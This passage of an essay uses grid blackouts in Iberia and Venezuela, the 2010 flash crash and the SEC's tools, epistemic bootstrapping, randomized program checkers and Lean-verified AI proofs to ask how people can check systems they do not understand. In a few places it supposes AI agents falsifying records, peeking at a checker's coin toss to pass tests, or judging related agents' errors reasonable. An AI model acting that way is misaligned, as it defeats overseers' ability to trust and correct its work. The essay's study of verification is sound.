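| 12:43 | 10 minutes | Power from France reaches Hernani |
| 13:30 | 1 hour | A line from France to Catalonia is working again |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 00:22 | 12 hours | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | 15½ hours | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
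| 07:00 | 18½ hours | Spain is meeting 99.95 per cent of demand |

Red Eléctrica first estimated that restoring all supply would take six to ten hours, according to Bloomberg's *Why Restarting a Power Grid After Massive Collapse Is So Hard* (2025).

Spain also had plenty of working power stations. Its gas-fired stations raised their output from about 5 GW before the blackout to about 12 GW during the recovery. The four nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely, with emergency generators powering their cooling systems, and took no part in the recovery. In Portugal, the grid operator restored the north with a black start at Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas-fired station kept only as a reserve. It restored the south using a 159 MW hydroelectric station and a connection to Spain.

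The engineers did all this before anyone knew why the grid had failed. Two weeks later, Linnert and colleagues, working from public data, still could not say why so much generation had suddenly disconnected. A full explanation came after almost eleven months, from an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel had 49 members, and experts from two operators outside the affected area led it.

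ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of its findings published in March 2026, attributes the rapid rise in voltage to many factors, including swings in the grid and weaknesses in how operators and power stations controlled voltage. Generators then disconnected one after another. According to Digital Substation, the panel could not fully reconstruct the swings in the minutes before the blackout because too few measuring devices had recorded them. The panel recommended testing black starts every three years and after significant changes to voltage controls or protection systems.

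In Spain and Portugal, the loop delayed recovery by less than a day. Some of that time would have been needed anyway, because operators have to reconnect customers gradually even when every station is ready to run.

### Venezuela, March 2019

A blackout in Venezuela began on 7 March 2019 and affected all 23 states. Real Instituto Elcano's *Blackouts in Venezuela* says that it lasted more than five days in most of the country. At least 26 people died in hospitals where equipment such as dialysis machines had stopped.

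Venezuela got about 80 per cent of its electricity from one hydroelectric complex, the Guri Dam. A fire in uncut vegetation under a high-voltage line from the dam most likely caused the blackout. President Nicolás Maduro blamed a cyberattack, but three engineers who knew the dam's systems told the Associated Press (2019) that this was almost impossible, because the dam's control computers were not connected to the internet.

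Five days after the blackout began, Molina Guzmán (2019) estimated in *Análisis de falla del Sistema Eléctrico Nacional* that restoring power to the whole country should have taken four to six hours. The estimate assumed that a substation on the main line had disconnected, and that the operators had equipment, working communications and qualified staff. By the time of the analysis, parts of the western state of Zulia had been without power for more than 100 hours.

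El Comercio (2019) reported that several states waited more than 30 hours for electricity to return, then lost it again on 9 March. The internet monitoring group NetBlocks (2019), measuring from outside the country, found that the first failure cut off 98 per cent of Venezuela's internet connections and that the second left only about 4 per cent working until the middle of the next day. After 140 hours, 73 per cent were back.

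Argus' *Venezuela struggling to restore thermal power units* (2019) describes a government assessment that reports a longer outage, lasting more than a week in 21 states. NetBlocks' measurements suggest that many places had at least some power within that week, so the assessment may be counting areas with intermittent power.

The need for electricity to start power stations was probably a small part of the problem. Some eastern regions had power again within hours, so operators had a working source. They had difficulty getting that power to the rest of the country and keeping it there. If the main line's substation was badly damaged, as Molina Guzmán thought possible, the remaining lines could carry only 15 to 20 per cent of the dam's output to central and western Venezuela.

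In principle, Venezuela's gas- and oil-fired stations could have restored power without the system that had failed. Their total capacity was 19 GW, more than the country needed, but by April only 16 per cent of it was working. Neglect had put many stations out of service, and others lacked fuel. Anurag Srivastava, an engineering professor, told the Associated Press that relying on one major source would probably slow the recovery.

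The country had also lost many of the people who knew how to run the grid. A union official quoted in Argus' *Blackouts cut Venezuela Mar oil output* (2019) said almost 30,000 skilled technicians had left the state electricity company since 2017, and that unskilled political appointees had replaced them. The figure comes from one person, but several other sources describe the same loss of skills.

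Attempts to restore power in Venezuela did further damage. Transformers exploded, and S&P Global Commodity Insights later reported that repeated efforts by unskilled workers had harmed generators, lines and transformers. Each failed attempt could therefore make the next one harder. Roblox's engineers also made several unsuccessful attempts at recovery, but they could replace a machine or reset their software in a few hours. If the last large transformer at the Guri substation had failed, Venezuela might have had to wait 40 days to import and install a replacement.

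Recovery from the first blackout took about a week, compared with Molina Guzmán's estimate of several hours. Another large blackout followed on 25 March, and at the end of the month Maduro announced 30 days of rationing. In October, 12 of the dam's 20 turbines were out of service. Full recovery was still possible with money, spare parts and skilled workers.

It was harder to find out what had happened in Venezuela than in Spain. The Spanish operator gave its government millions of data points, and ENTSO-E's panel could question the companies involved. Venezuela had not published statistics about its power system for eight years, and soldiers kept people away from the dam. "We don't know yet what happened because they're hiding it", the energy expert José Aguilar told the Associated Press. After several more years of blackouts, Chatham House still described the reports of a fire as unconfirmed.

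## How US regulators came to understand automated trading after the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares, investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). Unlike the investigators of the Venezuelan blackout, who lacked records because the government kept them secret, the agencies could demand almost any record from exchanges and trading firms, but there were far too many for people to read.

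### Twenty minutes that nobody could follow

Share prices had already been falling that day as investors worried about Greece's debts. At about 14:40 New York time, prices began to fall much faster. The main share indexes lost more than 5 per cent in five minutes, then gained more than 5 per cent in the next ten. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, was almost 1,000 points (9 per cent) below the previous day's close.

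Some shares fell much further. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 14:46 to one cent at 14:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). They fell this far because firms that normally buy and sell all day had withdrawn, leaving only placeholder bids that they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to sell at the best available price went to those bids.

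According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traders made 7.1 million trades in US shares between 14:40 and 15:00, or nearly 6,000 a second. About 250 firms processed trades in a single futures contract between 14:00 and 15:00. Seventeen high-frequency trading firms, whose programs can buy and sell automatically within thousandths of a second, accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the value of shares traded that day.

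The traders couldn't follow events either. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, described interviews with them in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). They still had their monitoring tools, unlike Roblox's engineers, who had lost some of theirs, but prices were moving so fast that they could not tell whether the market was really falling or their data was wrong. Many cut back or stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers. When shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent, Berman noted, there was not $25 million available in the entire market to buy them. They fell another 13 points before recovering.

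### Five months to reconstruct an afternoon

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, owned by CME Group in Chicago, so the CFTC had all the data within a few weeks. The data included the order book, which lists offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Staff could see how many contracts buyers were offering to buy, including at prices well below the current one.

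| Time on 6 May | E-mini contracts that buyers were offering to take |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Fewer than 50,000 |
| 14:40 | 15,000 |
| About 14:44 | About 1,000 |

Offers close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so traders who watched only those had little warning.

The SEC took much longer to assemble the records for shares. Every exchange kept them in its own format, and different brokers might know the same trader by different names. A dedicated team started collecting the data in June and did not have it all in one database until mid-August. People at the exchanges and trading firms warned the SEC that nobody could reconstruct the whole market to the millisecond, because the records contained too many delays and uncertainties. The staff mostly grouped the data by minute instead.

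Meanwhile, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed traders and exchanges, in up to four interviews a day. Traders who had withdrawn during the crash said they stopped because they were reaching their risk limits and did not trust what they were seeing. The staff had expected to hear a lot about conflicts between the exchanges' rules. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges carried on, and some exchanges had stopped sending orders to a rival that was responding slowly. But the traders who had withdrawn said these rules had generally not been a problem for them.

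The SEC and CFTC published a preliminary report after twelve days, but Berman said it contained no real explanations. Their final joint report came out on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

The joint report attributed the crash to a large sale in an already nervous market. At 14:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The program's sales averaged about 9 per cent of the market's volume, with no limit on price or time, so it could sell faster as the market got busier. High-frequency traders' programs reacted to the sale, and longer-term buyers could not keep up. The falling price alarmed share traders, who withdrew and caused a second shortage of buyers.

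Berman said he could have given his speech a few months earlier if the SEC had had a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all the exchanges. That is a rough estimate of the delay, which came more from scattered records than from needing the trading programs in order to understand them. The staff needed computers and databases, but not the programs that had done the trading.

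### Disputes about the cause

CME Group disagreed that its contract had caused the crash. Its response, reproduced in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), describes the 75,000 contracts as a genuine hedge to protect a $75 billion portfolio against losses. Having a good reason to sell, however, does not show what effect the sale had. In another account, CME Group points out that some shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. The separate shortage of buyers for shares described in the joint report can explain this.

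The program sold half of the contracts after 14:45, when the price was already rising, which is more difficult to explain if the sale caused the crash. The CFTC answered that the sale mattered mainly because it changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread. This is plausible but harder to test than a direct effect on the price.

In 2015 the US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders without intending to trade, so that other traders think prices are about to move. Sarao had allegedly placed many orders to sell E-minis at prices somewhat above the market, where nobody was likely to buy.

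Aldrich and colleagues bought order records from the CME and analysed them to the millisecond, along with data on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They found that large numbers of orders far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the joint report's explanation fitted the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not establish whether his trading had caused the crash.

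Aldrich and colleagues could not completely rule out Navinder Sarao as a cause of the crash. Nobody can disprove that some trading programs were watching his orders, which were far from the market price, and that this helped drive other traders away. Researchers don't have the code of the programs that were running that day, and they can't run the day again. An unexplained fault in the data also made reports of trades in SPY arrive later and later, starting at about the time the crash began. Once the reports were 90 seconds late, the system began to label them as delayed, and prices started to recover. Aldrich and colleagues did not know whether the late reports had helped cause the crash or were a symptom of it.

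Regulators regained part of their understanding. They could explain how the buyers had disappeared, and they knew enough to make deliberate changes to the market. Within months the exchanges were testing a rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. But almost six years later researchers were still arguing about what had set off the crash, and nobody could predict when another would happen.

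### Buying a tool from a trading firm

In 2013 the SEC launched the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which for the first time gave the agency data on every displayed order on the national exchanges, according to Flanagan's *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure* (2014). Tradeworx, which supplied the system, was itself a high-frequency trading firm that the SEC supervised. WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* raised this conflict of interest but welcomed the SEC's access to the data. American Banker reported in *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time* that the SEC put Berman in charge of a new office to oversee the system.

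The SEC stayed with Tradeworx for years. In a June 2017 notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2017), it said it intended to give the firm a MIDAS contract without competing bids. The contract later passed to MayStreet, a market data company, according to Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019). MayStreet had bought the business unit that ran MIDAS, so the change is not evidence that the SEC could have managed without it.

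The SEC had a practical reason to use a trading firm. Each exchange sells a detailed feed of its orders, but the feeds are so large and hard to process that mostly high-frequency traders and similar firms use them. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), the system collects about 1 billion records a day from 13 exchanges, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. Staff can analyse thousands of stocks over six months or a year, using 100 billion records at a time.

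MIDAS uses these records to rebuild order books. Suppose someone offers to sell 500 shares at $20.01, then withdraws 200 of them, and a buyer takes 100. That leaves 200 shares on the order book at that price. MIDAS repeats this calculation for every order, so staff can see what buyers and sellers were offering at any moment. In 2010, they needed three months to assemble data like this for a single day.

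### Following one order from start to finish

MIDAS can't show who placed an order or where it had been before it reached an exchange. If a broker splits an investor's order for 10,000 shares among three exchanges, the pieces look unrelated in MIDAS. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC first proposed three weeks after the crash, links them. Brokers and exchanges report each step in handling an order, and the system joins the steps under one identifier. It also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers, which solves the naming problem investigators had in 2010.

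According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC required the exchanges in 2012 to develop a plan for a consolidated audit trail, approved the plan in 2016, and was told in July 2024, 14 years after the crash, that the system was complete. The system took in 154 trillion events that year, or about 600 billion per trading day. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The exchanges cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

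The audit trail still has gaps. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini trades that began the crash. Since January 2026 it has not had to collect customers' names and addresses, which regulators now request from brokers when they need them. *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the audit trail's operators consider it a historical record, not a system for watching the market live.

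In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the audit trail, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Responsibility for it now lies with 29 exchanges and associations. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the audit trail under the proposal, which is open for comments until 25 January 2027.

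### If the tool had been an AI model

The SEC came to need automated tools, and it got one, MIDAS, from Tradeworx, a firm in the trade it was studying. This resembles premise 3 of the argument about AI, except that the premise requires the tool to share the system's faults, or at least to hide them. MIDAS had little room to do either. Staff could take a few seconds of an exchange's feed and work out the order book by hand, and the SEC publishes the methods behind its market statistics. If Tradeworx had left its own orders out of MIDAS, the exchanges' records would still have included them. Aldrich and colleagues used exchange records to test the government's claims about Sarao without needing MIDAS.

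MIDAS also relied on people to explain what had happened. An AI model could read the same records and write its own explanation. If the SEC had used one in 2010, and it had started with the staff's guess that the exchanges' conflicting rules were to blame, it would have found plenty of evidence, because the New York Stock Exchange did slow trading and other exchanges did stop sending orders to a rival. Staff could have checked every sentence of its report against the records, found no mistakes, and still missed that buyers had been leaving the E-mini all day.

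The SEC's staff gave up that guess partly because traders told them it was wrong. The trading programs' owners could explain why they had cut back or stopped. If AI agents had made those decisions, investigators might have had nobody to interview except the agents. A model related to the agents might then judge their mistakes reasonable, as the benefits agency's analysis agents did with the custody clause. The trading programs of 2010 also could not change the exchanges' records, whereas AI agents with wide access to a company's computers might falsify theirs.

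An AI model could still have safely converted the exchanges' records into a single format, a task that took much of the summer of 2010, because staff could have checked a random sample of the converted records against the originals. Staff would then have had the data when they began their interviews, and would still have had to work out the explanation themselves.

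## Checking the work of a system one does not trust

The SEC's staff could have tested an AI model's conversions because they had the original records to compare them with. People without such records might judge a system by its own output, which philosophers call epistemic bootstrapping and most of them think proves nothing. But computer scientists have found ways to use an untrusted program to help test itself, and mathematicians now use a small program to check proofs that AI writes.

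### A driver who trusts her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no evidence that it does. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), she also has no other way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. Since the reading matches her belief, she concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

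A broken gauge could have given her the same perfect record. She would have learned something by comparing the gauge with a dipstick. A gauge that points to one of five marks at random each day has about a one in ten million chance of matching the dipstick ten days in a row.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so under reliabilism her beliefs about the tank seem to be justified, along with everything she infers from them. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many other theories have the same problem. According to Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Cohen concluded that the problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable.

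In a later paper, *Bootstrapping*, Cohen considers someone who tests their colour vision by looking at things. The test is slightly useful, because if the colours seemed unstable, that would be a sign of trouble. But if red things always looked green to them, the test would not reveal it.

### Tests that cannot fail

Titelbaum tries to say exactly what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

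1. The investigator starts with no justification for believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows in advance that the investigation will not justify believing that the claim is false.
3. The investigator knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The jester will obey because the penalty for disobedience is death. The king hears an evening of stories, all of which happen to be true. Titelbaum thinks it would be absurd to say that the king now has good reason to believe the rumour, since he would have heard similar stories even if it were false. He connects this to Karl Popper's view that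 people can test a theory only if some result would count against it.

The minister's inquiry at the benefits agency has the same weakness, but only for some faults. The analysis agents misread the custody clause in the same way as the agents they were studying, so they approved those decisions. Their approval is no evidence that the agency read the clause correctly, though it may be evidence that the agency made few arithmetic mistakes, if the analysis agents would have noticed those.

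### Replies to the objection

James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) sets out the difficulty. People can't show that perception is reliable without relying on what they have perceived. If they must show this before trusting perception, they can never start trusting it, but if they don't have to, Roxanne also seems free to trust her gauge without first showing that it is reliable.

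According to Titelbaum, Wright's own solution is that people are entitled to trust a few basic sources, such as perception, without evidence, but that a fuel gauge is not one of them. I find this persuasive. An AI model seems much more like the gauge than like eyesight, because people can often check its answers in some other way.

Vogel himself doubted that a test is worthless just because it can have only one result. For example, a person who considers whether they are conscious will always correctly conclude that they are. Titelbaum answers that this person never lacked justification, so the case doesn't meet his first condition.

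Other philosophers try to block only the last part of Roxanne's reasoning. When she reads the gauge, she is choosing between possibilities such as a full tank and a half-full one, but when she asks whether the gauge is reliable, she also has to consider that it might be broken, which her earlier beliefs did not rule out. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley, 2014) defends a solution of this type. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that this sort of reasoning needs only modest restrictions.

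Barnett thinks Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed an untested gauge's fuel reading. On this view, asking an untested source about itself is no worse than asking it about anything else. A manager who has no evidence that an AI agent is reliable should therefore doubt its report on last month's claims as much as its report on its own honesty.

Barnett also describes an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Both a knight and a knave would say yes, and a fool might. Raymond would do better to ask questions whose answers he already knows. A knave would fail the first one, and a fool would have one chance in 1,024 of getting ten right.

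This works only for questions Raymond can answer himself, and people usually want an AI's help with questions they can't answer. Some of those questions have tests with equally good odds.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a program combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left number in the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. A program reports that the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

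In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to catch such errors without repeating the multiplication. The tester tosses a coin for each column to make a list of 0s and 1s, called a vector, then multiplies *B* by this vector and *A* by the result. If the reported product is correct, multiplying it by the same vector gives the same answer. With two columns there are four possible vectors.

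| Random vector | *A* × (*B* × vector) | Reported product × vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one test has an even chance of catching it. The chance is never lower, however large the matrices are. If a column of the product contains a wrong number, the tester can group all the possible vectors into pairs that differ only in their entry for that column. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds the error to one side of the comparison, so the two sides can't match for both vectors in a pair. At least one vector in each pair exposes the error, so at least half of all vectors do.

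A correct matrix product always passes, while a wrong one has at most a 1 in 2^*k* chance of passing *k* independent tests, which is less than one in a million after 20 tests. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. Each test takes at most three million, so all 20 take at most 6 per cent as many.

The tester must keep the vector secret until the program has reported the product. If the program had access to the vector (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. Wheeler suggested keeping the second compiler secret for a similar reason.

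### Asking the program again about a shuffled graph

Freivalds' tester does the arithmetic without help from the suspect program. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed how a tester can use the suspect program's answers to check it. One of their examples is about graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines.

A seating plan that records only who sits next to whom is a graph whose points are the guests. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points in one can turn it into the other. One round table of six guests is not isomorphic to two round tables of three, even though every guest has two neighbours in both plans. The difference is easy to see in a picture, but harder to see in a long list of pairs of names. With only 20 guests, there are more than two billion billion renamings to try.

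Suppose a program compares seating plans G and H and answers that they are not isomorphic. The checker then repeats these steps:

1. Toss a coin to choose G or H.
2. Give all the guests in the chosen plan new names at random.
3. Ask the program whether the shuffled plan is isomorphic to G.

The program should answer yes if the coin chose G and no if it chose H, since it has already answered that G and H are different. A correct program will pass every time.

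Now suppose the program was wrong, and G and H are the same plan with different names. A shuffled copy of G then looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so nothing in the question shows which way the coin fell. In each round, the program has an even chance of giving the answer the checker expects. Its chance of passing *k* rounds is 1 in 2 to the power of *k*, just as in Freivalds' test. The checker can find the mistake without knowing how to compare graphs.

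If the program instead classifies two graphs as isomorphic, the checker queries it further to work out how to rename one graph's points to get the other, then confirms that every line matches.

Roxanne also used a source to test itself, but her gauge could not have failed the test. The graph program can fail its test because only the checker has the result of the coin toss that selected the plan.

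Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer depends only on the current question, but AI agents also adapt to earlier ones. Many checkers ask several related questions and test whether the answers fit together, so a program that remembered its earlier answers could keep its false answers consistent. The graph check is unusually resistant to this, because remembering earlier rounds doesn't help a program guess a new coin toss. But an agent with access to the checker's computer might look up how the coin fell.

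The benefits agency could try something similar by resubmitting old claims with the names changed. This would expose agents that treat identical households differently, but not the custody error, because the agents misread the clause the same way every time, much as red always looks green to the person in Cohen's example.

### Proofs that need trust only in a small program

Mathematicians can check a much wider range of answers because they can ask for a proof, but checking proofs by hand is slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. One remedy is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks every step.

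Lean has many features that help people and AI systems find proofs, and any of them could contain mistakes. But a proof counts only if it passes the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from fixed logical rules. The same check applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. As with Guix's 357-byte seed, people have to trust one small program instead of a very large one.

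De Moura writes in his slides *Lean* (2026) that Lean is written in Lean, which makes it partly self-hosting, like the compilers. He adds that users can export proofs and check them independently, so they don't have to rely on a single checker. This is useful because Lean's kernel has had at least one "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions the bug but argues that a Lean check is still valuable evidence, as long as people first run some tests on any code that AI wrote.

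People also have to trust that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might state this for all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include 0, and the statement would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but, barring a bug, would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

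In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything.

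A similar gap exists in a more recent result, which OpenAI posted in December 2026 in six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but OpenAI says in the papers that there are infinitely many.

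Even running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code. Xena describes trying to check it on a computer that ran out of memory, after which Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code was also kept isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

### The longest proof in mathematics

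The classification of finite simple groups shows how much easier it can be to check a statement than a proof. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Its acceptance depended partly on trust and consensus, and *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, covers their role in its history of the project.

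*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean in October 2026. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The agents found many small errors in the published work and 34 more noteworthy problems. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the proof. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. According to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.), the Lean version avoids the flaw by a different route.

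The published proof had contained an error that AI helped to reveal. Nobody has to trust the agents' work, because Lean's kernel checks it. Reading all the code at 1,000 lines a day would take 118 years, but understanding the theorem's statement requires reading only about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take less than a week. The definitions build on Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked.

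However, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But if the definition added something that did not belong, the theorem would still be true and the proof would still pass, so someone still needs to read the 5,600 lines.

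Premise 4 of the argument about AI is that people who don't understand a system can't check what it reports. Lean is a clear exception, because a mathematician can use it to confirm that a theorem is true without following the proof or knowing anything about the AI that wrote it.

### Understanding a counterexample after checking it

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The numbers may be complex numbers, which extend the ordinary ones. The conjecture was that if such a map turns different inputs into different outputs near every point, then no two different inputs, however far apart, give the same output, so anyone could work back from an output to a single input.

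In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that disproves it. The map takes three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and gives the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third part of the output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 at the third.

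*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and other people released Lean verifications the same day. Because one of the checks used Isabelle, a fault in Lean alone could not explain why they all succeeded.

It was harder to see why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), written the next day, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but says the construction looks like "a massive miracle". For it to work, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, but a polynomial of this kind has only 120 adjustable numbers. Tao thinks nobody would be likely to find it by brute force.

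Another mathematician had already explained the map in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation so that as little as possible seemed like a coincidence. He multiplies a linear polynomial, which has one root, by a quadratic polynomial, which has two, to get a cubic polynomial with three. Any of the three roots could have come from the linear polynomial, so three different pairs can give the same cubic. This explains why three inputs to the map have the same output.

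The map also has to be reversible near every point, so Tao requires the linear polynomial's root to differ from the other two roots. A small change then can't swap it with either of them, so anyone who knows roughly where it started can still identify it.

The last step is to choose a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Only one of the three kinds of slice works. In the full post on his blog, What's new, Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He also discloses that he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. He was using AI to understand something that AI had helped to find, but this did little harm, because he wrote out the argument in full and other mathematicians can follow every line.

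In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) tried a more elementary approach. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, though partly through the calculation that he could not fully explain.

Other results can take longer to understand. Tao titled his August 2026 post on a counterexample to the HRT conjecture *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. The conjecture said that copies of a signal shifted in time and frequency can never exactly cancel each other out.

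On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted someone who said that OpenAI's October papers were mostly hard to read, even for experts. This person predicts that people will eventually understand the proofs and write clearer versions, but says several times that this "will take time". A colleague of this person asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got one. A reader who knows the field can judge whether such a version makes sense, and can consult the formal proof if there is one.

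Formal proofs could also become a burden if people produce them carelessly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a poorly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

Mathematicians did similar work on the classification of finite simple groups long before AI could help. Scientific American (2015) reported that four experts had written a 350-page overview of the proof. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a group that was then partway through rewriting the whole proof by hand. Axiom's agents had a human proof to translate and people who could explain its strategy, whereas OpenAI's papers have no earlier human version.

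### Questions that have no checker

A mathematician can leave a theorem half understood for years without harming anyone, because the theorem won't change. The benefits agency has to act on its AI system's answers while the system keeps changing. It can check some of those answers the way one checks a proof or a matrix product, but not all of them.

| Question for the benefits agency | Can people check the answer without understanding the system? |
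|---|---|
| Did the software calculate this household's payment correctly? | Yes. A clerk can calculate it again. |
| Does the software follow a given set of formal rules in every case? | Yes, if someone can supply a formal proof. |
| Do the formal rules match what parliament meant by shared custody? | No. People have to interpret the law. |
| Why did payments to separated parents fall? | Partly. People can test some consequences of an explanation. |
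| What would happen if the agency changed the rules next year? | Only afterwards, or by trusting a forecast. |
| Is the new system fair to separated parents? | No. People can check the figures but still disagree about fairness. |

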